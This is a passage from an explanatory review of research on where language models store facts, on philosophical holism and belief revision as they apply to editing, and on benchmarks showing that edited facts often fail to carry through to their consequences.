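| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
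| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths include the initial step that turns tokens into vectors. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one also produced the right answer.

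The model often needs more than the vector at the end of the path to produce the fact. Hochman and colleagues copied that vector into all the later layers and replaced everything before it with activations from the other prompt. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the main paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, the answer also depended on earlier versions of the name's vector, which the model can access through attention when processing later words in the prompt.

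Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is spread across many layers, but the path lengths alone don't establish this. As they acknowledge, a layer on the path may retrieve part of the fact, prepare the vector for retrieval, or convert what another layer has retrieved into a usable form. A path of six layers could therefore contain only one that supplies the fact. The alternative paths are stronger evidence against a single store, because they mostly use deeper layers. But the search required only that they differ from the main path, so they can still share layers with it.

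It is also unclear whether models use these alternatives. Hochman and colleagues caution that the deeper paths may play no part in a normal run and could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". The paths' depth also depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with an earlier version of Merkel's own vector instead of activations from the Gates prompt, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers later. But the models may contain more redundancy than the search found, because it takes the longest jump each time and so misses many possible paths.

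Redundancy can also make the results of causal tracing misleading, since the method usually restores several neighbouring layers at once. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an example from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten layers at a time produced two peaks, one in layers 0 to 8 and the other in layers 18 to 25. When the researchers disabled layers one at a time, no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. The later peak was the sum of many small, overlapping contributions. The early peak was a real effect, but it depended on the layers working together. Restoring all of layers 0 to 8 scored 0.936, about as much as restoring the whole network, whereas restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 without the first layer's attention scored 0.781.

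### Are there really backups?

Models also seem to compensate when researchers switch a component off, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents for factual recall. When the researchers disabled an attention layer, another attention layer contributed more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's favoured word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the score the word had lost. This makes it hard to say which component is responsible for an answer, the one that normally produces it or the ones that make up for its absence.

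Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components aren't backups at all. They had four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just switching these neurons off, the researchers varied the strength of their signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of most later components to the right verdict followed a straight line:

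contribution = a + gλ

If a component has a = 1 and g = −3, it contributes −2 with a normal signal, which works against the right verdict, and +1 with no signal. This change can make the component look like a backup, even though it follows the same rule in both cases. A true backup's contribution would stay constant while the signal was working and rise only once the signal failed. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to changes in the signal, and 52 of those had a negative g.

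This is a good explanation for much of the compensation researchers see when they disable part of a model. It doesn't directly explain the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found by rerouting a subject's vectors through different layers. Ahmad and colleagues also mainly studied true-or-false judgments, and the neurons they found helped with statements about many subjects. These neurons are important for judging whether a statement is true, but they don't store individual facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

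### One fact in several question formats

A database uses the same entry to answer "What is the capital of France?" and to check whether Paris is the capital of France. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. It puts 230 facts into six formats: a sentence to complete, a gap to fill, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a question asking for the wrong option, and a statement to judge true or false.

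Elhelo and colleagues began with 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B, most of them saved during its initial training. If a model uses one store of facts for all formats, a fact it knows in one format should also be known in any other format it has learned to handle. They counted a fact as known when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6. They counted a format as learned when the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in it. In 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that they could test, the model did not yet know the fact in that format by the time it should have if the store were shared. For a version with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

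A quarter of the facts is a low threshold. A model that has only just reached it may still be learning the format, so facts could appear late in that format even if all formats draw on a shared store. A statistical test on the same data avoids this problem. If facts and formats had independent effects, the log-probability of a right answer would be the sum of an average, a term for the fact and a term for the format. Instead, some facts were unusually easy or hard in particular formats, and this interaction explained about 4% of the variation early in training and 23% in the final model.

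Knowledge also transferred better from formats that made the model produce the answer than from formats that made it choose between options or judge statements. Facts learned by producing the answer appeared on time in other formats at rates of 40% to 90%. For facts learned by choosing or judging, the rates were 3% to 42%, excluding transfer to true-or-false judgments. Some of the apparent separation may therefore come from partial knowledge, since picking Paris from a list of four cities takes less knowledge than naming it.

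Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that support one fact in one format. For each combination, they trained a filter that selects MLP neurons and attention heads. The training rewarded small selections that met three conditions:

- Removing the selected parts makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Copying their activations into a prompt with the subject's name blanked out brings the answer back.
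- Neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

The researchers tested these selections on countries and their official languages in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. Removing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by no more than 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Copying the activations into the blanked prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by blanking the name. They measured all this on wordings they hadn't used in the search. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model they tried, removing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 10% to 93% and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 2%.

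Elhelo and colleagues argue against the possibility that the model has a single store and the search found only the connections from it to each format. If that were so, damage to a format's connections should affect every fact in that format, and damage to the store should affect the fact in every format, but neither happened. A connection could serve just one fact in one format, but then it would already contain information about which fact it serves.

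This shows that format-specific parts exist, at least for the well-known facts in the experiment. It doesn't rule out a shared core as well, because the search penalised any selection that affected several formats. The main experiment also required the selections for different formats to have no parts in common. Without that requirement, the selections still shared only about 5% of their neurons, though this is more than ten times the overlap between random selections from the same layers.

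### How reasoning reaches a fact by another route

If different formats rely on different parts of a model, the model might get around damage to the parts for one format by using another format. Elhelo and colleagues tested the effect of a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They tested Gemma-2-9B on landmarks and the countries they are in. Removing the parts for the question's format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

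They also removed the parts for another format, choosing the one whose removal did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. When it reasons, the model apparently recovers a fact partly by using what it has learned for other formats. But reasoning also involves writing more text, which gives the damage more chances to cause an error, so the larger drop may somewhat overstate how much the model relies on other formats.

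Reasoning helps undamaged models recall facts too. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on or off. Most of the questions could be answered with a single fact and no working out. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was right. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions. The models must have contained many facts that they could hardly ever produce when answering directly.

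In Gemini 2.5 Flash, part of the benefit of reasoning came from more computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Beyond a certain length, more repetition didn't help.

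Related facts helped further. The researchers took the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla". It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text of a similar length.

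So the details around a fact can help a model retrieve it, which means elaboration doesn't always come after retrieval. Elaboration can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. These results don't show where the facts are stored, since a single store with several ways in would fit them about as well as several stores.

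### A narrow way in

Facts about a person or place could be spread across the network even if a model seems to access them through a single neuron, called an entity cell. Yona and colleagues suggest that these cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". Suppressing the Obama cell could therefore block recall of facts that depend on many other parts of the network, just as losing a library's only catalogue card for an author could make the author's books impossible to find even though they are still on the shelves.

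Most entity cells are in the earliest layers, and the main paths of Hochman and colleagues usually end in the early or early-middle layers, so the cell could be one of the first steps on the path. If the cell is a gate, suppressing it should also block the alternative paths, but neither study tested this. The two studies also got their clearest results from different models. Hochman and colleagues could decode the subject's full name from its vectors on only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Either their method missed the name on other paths, or many facts don't require the model to identify the subject so explicitly.

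Entity cells don't conflict with the format-specific parts either. The search by Elhelo and colleagues would have excluded a cell that helps with every question about Obama, because removing it would affect all the formats.

Whether knowledge is localised or distributed is therefore several questions. An entity may have a single point of access, as many well-known ones do in Qwen2.5-7B, while each fact about it takes several layers to compute. The same fact may also rely on different parts of the model in different question formats. Kinds of fact may differ too. Hochman and colleagues saw signs that a model needs fewer layers to recall a continent than a company's headquarters, but the ordering of relations varied between models. "Localised" can also mean either that a small set of parts is enough or that only one such set exists. The format experiments support the first meaning and are evidence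 against the second.

Defenders of localisation can still argue that each stage of recall happens in a particular place in the network, and that knowing where helps with editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide, because it scores components only by their effect on the output. Instead, they looked for the MLP layers that add a fact to the subject's vector. For athletes, they trained probes on each layer to read off the person's sport, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For other facts, they traced which MLP layers fed the components that write the answer. They then trained only the chosen layers on the new facts.

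Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, these edits held up better in multiple-choice questions than edits to parts chosen by causal tracing or than training the whole model. The old answers were also harder to bring back. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, the other half returned more slowly or not at all.

The multiple-choice result also suggests that different formats share some processing in the layers that look facts up. For the athletes, Guo and colleagues had trained the edit on a plain sentence, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", yet it also changed multiple-choice answers. That would be surprising if each format had a completely separate store. But those layers handle many facts at once, so the result locates a stage of recall rather than any one fact.

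## The view that a fact cannot be changed apart from what depends on it

Suppose an editor found every part of a model that supplies the Eiffel Tower's city, changed them all to produce "Rome", and disturbed nothing else. Holists would say the job was still unfinished. Their objection concerns what the editor set out to do, so knowing more about where a model stores facts wouldn't answer it. The argument has three premises:

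1. What a belief amounts to depends partly on what its holder infers from it. A model that outputs "Rome" but sends visitors to Paris hasn't fully come to believe that the tower is in Rome.
2. Changing one belief and holding all the others fixed usually leaves a contradiction.
3. Several repairs would remove the contradiction, and the request doesn't choose among them.

If so, "change only this fact" is an incomplete instruction.

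### Revising beliefs as a body

The argument goes back to W. V. Quine's 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Quine held that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", so no statement has its own set of experiences that would count for or against it. A prediction depends on many assumptions at once, so its failure shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers could have blamed the laws. Instead they kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune.

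According to Quine, people can keep any statement if they change enough of the others, and no statement is immune to revision. In practice, they change their beliefs as little as possible. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will give up a belief about Elm Street rather than one about physics.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, helped turn this kind of picture into a formal theory, which philosophers call AGM after their initials. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the problem with a database of four statements:

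- All European swans are white.
- The bird in the trap is a swan.
- The bird comes from Sweden.
- Sweden is part of Europe.

The bird turns out to be black. At least one statement must be given up, and logic doesn't determine which. Even someone who gives up the first statement has to decide how much of it to keep. Perhaps all European swans except this one are white, or perhaps all except some of the Swedish ones.

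AGM treats revision as two steps. Let K be a set of beliefs together with everything that follows from them, and let p be the new belief. The believer removes enough of K that it no longer implies "not p", then adds p and its consequences:

revised K = (K after removing "not p") + p

The hard part is removing "not p" from K. AGM starts with the largest subsets of K that don't imply "not p". A *selection function* picks the best of these, and the beliefs common to all the selected subsets survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that the choice can follow a ranking of beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature generally rank above single facts. Logic only sets conditions on the ranking, so the believer has to supply it.

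### Was the tower moved, or always in Rome?

A small version of the Eiffel Tower edit shows how this works. Suppose a model has three relevant beliefs, and takes for granted that nothing stands in two cities at once:

- **a:** Workers built the tower in Paris.
- **b:** Nobody has moved it since.
- **c:** A building stays where workers put it unless somebody moves it.

Together these imply that the tower isn't in Rome. The edit adds that it is. Three largest subsets are compatible with this:

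| Beliefs kept | Belief given up | What the model should then hold |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | a | Workers built the tower in Rome |
| a and c | b | Workers built it in Paris and somebody moved it |
| a and b | c | It got from Paris to Rome without anybody moving it |

Entrenchment rules out the last option, because c is a general rule about buildings, but it doesn't clearly favour either of the others. If the selection function picks both, only c survives, and the model should represent that workers built the tower in Rome or somebody moved it there, without favouring either explanation. That state is rational, but the model could no longer answer a simple question about where the tower was built.

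The two plausible stories, that the Eiffel Tower was always in Rome and that it has moved there, require different operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *revision*, which takes in new information about an unchanged world, from *update*, which follows a change in the world. Suppose a woman knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If she learns that the object is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine, but not if she learns that somebody has just put a book there. Similarly, the model's answers about 1889 should change if the tower was always in Rome, which is a revision, but not if it has moved, which is an update. Attaching a date to each belief would distinguish the two cases, but the usual edit, (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome), has no date.

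Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, proves that the advice to choose the repair that changes least gives an editor no guidance on its most straightforward reading. On that reading, a repair alters a belief if it drops an old one or adds a new one, and one repair is smaller than another if the beliefs it alters are only some of those the other alters.

- Take any belief q in A. "The tower is in Rome, and q" must be new, because the old beliefs denied that the tower was in Rome. So A added it, B must have added it too, and B therefore contains q.
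- Take any belief r in B. "Either the tower is not in Rome, or r" followed from the old beliefs, and B still contains it. B didn't alter it, so A didn't either. Since A also places the tower in Rome, A contains r.

A and B therefore contain exactly the same beliefs, so no two different repairs can be ranked in this way. An editor can still rank them by giving some beliefs more weight than others, but the request didn't include those weights.

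### Twelve problems with editing

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing inherits these difficulties, and they list twelve open problems. The problems of many possible worlds and of an edit's missing context bear directly on the holist argument, as do several others.

One problem Hase and colleagues raise is that the right response to new information depends on background beliefs. They illustrate this with an old puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so seeing a green apple should slightly support the claim that all ravens are black. How much it does so depends on how many unobserved objects the observer thinks there are. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence and both be rational. Similarly, an edited model's strange answer might be a failure of the edit, or it might follow sensibly from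 the model's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing research that had checked which was the case.

The hardest edits to make are also the hardest to judge. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock. Nobody can list all the consequences of such a change, so nobody can write a test that checks whether a model handles them correctly. Ordinary edits raise a milder version of the problem. If a newly discovered species turns out to be a vertebrate, a model should adjust its estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

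Others concern whether a model has beliefs that an editor could revise at all. It might be more like a database, in which case the people who filled it are responsible for any inconsistency. Or it might have beliefs but no learned way of revising them. Models learn from a fixed body of text and then a fixed set of human judgments, and neither requires them to fit new information into what they already know. Training a model a little more on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" may therefore not lead it to revise its beliefs in any real sense. Hase and colleagues mention some evidence to the contrary, which is that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative during finetuning.

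### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that they could calculate the right answers instead of arguing over them. They used Wikidata, a public database, to generate 204 million tokens of simple statements about people, places and other things. Some properties made others more likely, so where a person was educated, for example, affected which occupations they were likely to have. The researchers trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on this text, and fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same statements.

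For a person's occupation, the reasoner considers every place where the person might have studied:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation given school) × P(school)

As an invented example, suppose an edit makes the reasoner 95% sure that Ann studied at an architecture school, where 60% of former students become architects. At the only other school she could have attended, 10% do. The probability that Ann is an architect should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%. There is a correct probability for her occupation even though the edit doesn't mention it.

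Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a light form of finetuning that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. These are the results for the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as Ann's occupation. Accuracy means agreement with the ideal reasoner:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
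| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit changed the target fact and barely affected other subjects, but it changed almost none of the facts that depended on the target. In one case, changing where Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model now produced the new statement about her education, but its output did not affirm that the statement "is true".

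The result supports the holist's complaint about isolated edits, but it also shows that a fact can change apart from what depends on it, at least in this model. So holism can be right only about what should happen when a belief changes, since it doesn't describe what every network does.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether editing destroys links between facts, because the model may never have had them. The model could score 97% on occupations by memorising each person's occupation separately. Its probabilities for logically related statements were incoherent even before the edits, and it apparently hadn't learned what "and" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their results come from a tiny model from 2024, and measurements of ripple effects in ordinary language models are better evidence about how those models behave.

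### Stating what stays fixed

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose completing each edit instruction with a *deduction anchor*, a set of existing beliefs that the editor assumes will stay true. The *editing boundary* is everything that follows from the anchor and the new fact together. The editor removes any old belief that conflicts with the boundary, then adds the new fact and its consequences.

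They argue that earlier research implicitly used one of two bad anchors. The first is empty. It keeps no other beliefs, so the new fact has almost no consequences. "The tower is in Rome" doesn't imply that the tower is in Italy unless the model may also assume that Rome is in Italy. The second keeps every belief that doesn't contradict the new fact by itself. It would keep both "Rome is in Italy" and "the tower is in France", but together with the edit these place the tower in two countries, or Rome in France. The beliefs then contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

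A language model given a false statement won't start asserting everything, but it may become less sure of what it knew. Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of cities, A and B, in different countries. They put a false statement such as "A is located near to B" before a question about which country A is in. The models became less certain of their answers, and this effect seemed larger in models that were better at reasoning.

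Liu and colleagues then replaced bare facts with short descriptions of events, which imply an anchor without listing it. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions for edits from CounterFact. Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B generally answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt contained the event description instead of the bare fact. Liu and colleagues also had a model write questions and answers about each event, then trained the same model on them. This improved factual consistency by more than 55% over existing methods.

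Greater certainty doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the event's implications came from GPT-3.5. Before writing the descriptions, GPT-3.5 also discarded any edit that couldn't happen as a future event, so the approach covers cases in which the tower moves to Rome but not those in which it was always there. Correcting a model's mistake about the past normally involves the second kind of edit. A longer account of the altered world could cover both kinds, which is one reason to train models on many documents about a false fact instead of a single sentence.

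### Do models protect their central beliefs?

Holists expect some beliefs to be harder to give up than others. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) looked for this difference in nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected 1,709 general facts, mostly scientific, and paired each with an observation that seemed to contradict it. For example, "sharks live in oceans" might be paired with an observation of a shark in a freshwater lake.

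In one task, the model chose between two explanations for an observation that conflicted with a general fact. One denied the fact, and the other appealed to something more peripheral, such as unusual conditions or a mistaken observation. GPT-4 kept the fact 79.5% of the time. In another task, the model chose whether to revise the general fact or a statement that nothing unusual had happened. GPT-4 kept the fact only 15.6% of the time, and every other model except the smallest also kept it less often than in the first task. For example, given an observation that a kidney was not in the abdomen, GPT-4 chose to revise "Kidney is located in the abdomen" rather than the claim that there had been no mistake.

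Five people did the revision task on a sample of 100 questions. Three of them protected the general facts more than half the time, and all five did so more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Kim and Thorne conclude that the models follow holism only in part. But the two tasks pose nearly the same choice, so much of the difference in results may come from the wording. In the revision task, protecting the general fact requires choosing a negative statement to reject, which is easy to get wrong. Some of the supposedly bad answers are also reasonable. If someone has found magnetic cardboard, "cardboard is always nonmagnetic" is false, and Quine explicitly allows general statements to be revised. The experiment is best read as evidence that these older models didn't have one stable ranking of beliefs that they applied to every question, and it provides little evidence about current models.

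### Does meaning depend on everything else?

The premise that a belief depends on its inferential links has many critics. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore attack the stronger theory that an expression's meaning *is* its role in inference. They argue that the theory must take one of two forms and that neither works.

If every inference counts toward meaning, the meaning of a phrase no longer comes from the meanings of its parts. Someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow", though not from "brown" or from "cow". If only some inferences count, the theory needs a principled way to separate those that fix meaning from those that reflect opinions about the world. This distinction is close to the one between analytic and synthetic statements, which Quine rejected, so it is awkward for his followers to rely on it. However,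 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* notes that philosophers have become more optimistic about finding a workable version of the distinction.

Holism about meaning may also have an implausible consequence. If changing any belief changes the meaning of the words involved, "Eiffel Tower" no longer means the same thing in a model that places the tower in Rome. Nobody could then edit a fact about the tower or change their mind about it.

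Jackman argues in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* that this consequence doesn't follow, because meaning can depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. Similarly, an election result depends on every vote, but changing one vote rarely changes the result. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, accepts that the problems arise in principle but argues that holists can avoid them in practice.

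The argument about editing needs a much weaker claim than the ones in dispute. Even if "Eiffel Tower" keeps its meaning whatever the model believes, "the tower is in Rome", "workers built it in Paris" and "nobody has moved it" still conflict, and the editor still has to choose which to change. Fodor and Lepore's position would remove the objection that a model with an isolated new answer doesn't really believe it, but not the practical objection that such a model gives bad directions.

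### Beliefs in fragments

Another objection is that people aren't consistent either. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled having believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs were in fragments, and he used different fragments on different occasions. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), argue that an account of someone's mind must specify which information is available for which purposes. For example, many people can't think of an English word ending in "mt" but can confirm at once that "dreamt" is one.

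Language models look fragmented in much the same way, given the evidence that they use partly different components for the same fact when the question format changes. If so, an edit that changes only one fragment may be an ordinary change of belief, and holists may be asking more of models than people can manage. Hase and colleagues make the related point that a sensible agent doesn't stop what it is doing to work out all the consequences of one surprising observation.

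The holist can answer with a distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Isaac Levi, between what a person is committed to believing and what they actually believe. AGM's belief sets contain the commitments, which include every logical consequence, and nobody actually believes all of those. The theory is meant to set a standard for revising beliefs, not to describe anyone's memory. Lewis himself changed his mind about the directions once he put his fragments together.

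This reply works when a model has to combine facts, for example to plan a trip. It is less convincing when the model only has to fill in one field of a form, where a correct fragment may be enough. But if anything, fragmentation makes the instruction "change only this fact" even less complete, because the editor also has to specify which tasks the change should affect.

### Should anyone edit models fact by fact?

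Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, conclude that editing is the wrong way to keep models accurate. They point out that models learn to produce plausible text, so training should lead them to repeat common falsehoods. There are also too many facts to edit. Wikidata had about 107 million notable items in October 2023, and the world changes daily. Even at one fact per item, the batch of 10,000 edits that MEMIT made in GPT-J would cover only about one in ten thousand items. Editors would have to choose which facts mattered, and errors in obscure facts would go unnoticed because nobody would test them.

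They also use a version of the holist argument. Keeping a set of beliefs consistent after each change is computationally hard, even for systems that store beliefs as explicit logical statements, so they expect editing to keep a model's beliefs only roughly consistent. This is a reason to doubt that any method will get every consequence right, but a weaker reason to give up on editing, since people face the same difficulty and get by with approximations.

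Some of their examples are questions that a model shouldn't be edited to answer. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should reject the question, and replacing one agency with another doesn't help it do that.

Pinter and Elhadad would keep model editing as a tool for studying models. For factual work, they would mostly store facts outside the model, in documents or databases that it looks up before answering. People could then update a fact by changing its record, and the model could cite its source. Hase and colleagues oppose abandoning model editing because they think people need to be able to control individual beliefs in the model itself.

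External storage addresses the problem of scale well, but it only partly answers the holist. Pinter and Elhadad report that GPT-3 often used retrieved information properly but in many cases still wrote text based on outdated information from its weights. If a record places the tower in Rome and no record covers whether somebody moved it there, the model will have to fall back on what it learned in training, that workers built it in Paris.

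## Whether a changed fact carries through to its consequences

If an edit changes a model's answer about who is British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" Two benchmarks from 2023 showed that edited models usually fail such tests. An edited fact doesn't by itself determine everything else that would change, so both benchmarks mostly test consequences that follow from simple rules or from a chain of recorded facts.

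### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced the *RippleEdits* benchmark. Its name refers to *ripple effects*, the other facts that should change when one fact does. They took facts from Wikidata, wrote rules by hand for what depends on each kind of relation, and generated questions within two steps of the edited fact. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. It leads to six kinds of test:

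| Test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling |
| Facts about the new sibling | Carminowe's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Facts that lead to Prince | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sibling called Carminowe |
| Other names | Prince Rogers Nelson has a sibling called Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
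| Other relations | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only tests that relied on facts the model could already state correctly. Even so, three weight-editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject. Logical generalization was much harder for famous subjects. With ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% on popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on an edit to a famous person.

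In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", 20.5% repeated the original answer, and the rest were wrong in some new way. In most of these failures, the edit had disturbed the related fact without correcting it.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, built questions from chains of two to four facts. One question is which city contains the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, has its headquarters there. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Since Watt worked for the university, the new answer is Beijing.

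GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly before editing. After MEMIT edits, it could state 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly. After ROME edits, it answered 7.4% correctly. The models and methods are old, but these results changed what researchers expected of an edit.

### The reversal curse

Models can miss a consequence of a fact even when it involves no second fact. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". They finetuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. The problem also affects facts learned in ordinary training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but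 when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

ROME's edits have a similar limitation, because ROME derives the key from the subject's name. Berglund and colleagues noted that models can reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the reversal curse concerns how training stores a fact.

### Why stating the fact in the prompt worked better

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On randomly chosen facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with this method, compared with 48.7% with ROME. A likely reason is that the name "Carminowe" is then part of the text, so the model processes it as a name from the first layer, and attention can draw on it at any later layer. A weight edit has to produce something equivalent inside the network.

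Putting new facts in the prompt also works better than changing the model's weights on problems that involve more than following a chain. In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested superlatives, comparisons, sorting, counting, sums and differences. One question asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups, after an edit that swaps facts about the two teams. They measured how often a model's answer changed from the old correct one to the new correct one. For 13-billion-parameter models that reasoned before answering, the rate was 44.7% with the new facts in the prompt, 11.5% after finetuning and 5.5% after MEMIT edits.

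Finetuning and MEMIT failed for different reasons. Finetuning taught the models the individual facts, but they seldom recalled them while reasoning. In 86.8% of responses, their conclusions still followed from the facts they stated, compared with 89.7% before editing. After MEMIT edits, this fell to 15.4%, so the edits had damaged the models' general ability to reason in text. The test is hard for MEMIT, which is designed for simple subject-relation-object triples, because many of the facts have complicated subjects or several correct objects. Larger models made better use of facts in the prompt, but were no better at using facts from finetuning.

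Prompting requires someone to put the right fact in the prompt, which is easy with one edit and difficult with thousands. Zhong and colleagues built a system called MeLLo that keeps edits in an external store, splits each question into smaller ones and looks up a relevant edit for each. With GPT-J, it answered 38.9% of questions when the store held the edits for one question, but 14.2% when it held the edits for 3,000.

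A new fact can also disrupt the model's reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that adding new facts to the context could cut accuracy on multi-step questions by over 80%. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes tried to resolve the conflict between the new fact and its existing knowledge instead of moving to the next step. The paper's remedy is to have the model plan its steps first, with blanks in place of names, and then fill in the blanks.

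### Scoring with part of the answer supplied

Early results also overstated how well weight edits did on the direct question. Many evaluations used *teacher forcing*, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The test appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and checks its prediction for each token of the answer. Each prediction therefore uses the correct earlier tokens.

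Suppose an edit is meant to change the Eiffel Tower's location in a model from Paris to Rio de Janeiro, and each word of the new answer is one token. A model that has learned nothing from the edit would still answer "Paris". But once the test supplies "Rio", which nobody does in ordinary use, the model will probably predict "de" and then "Janeiro", and so get two of the three tokens right.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method scored lower when the model had to write the answer itself than under teacher forcing. The weakest methods lost the most, so teacher forcing had also hidden differences between methods. Newer research such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats freely written answers as a core measure. RippleEdits already did this in 2023, so teacher forcing doesn't explain its low scores.

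### Where a two-step question goes wrong
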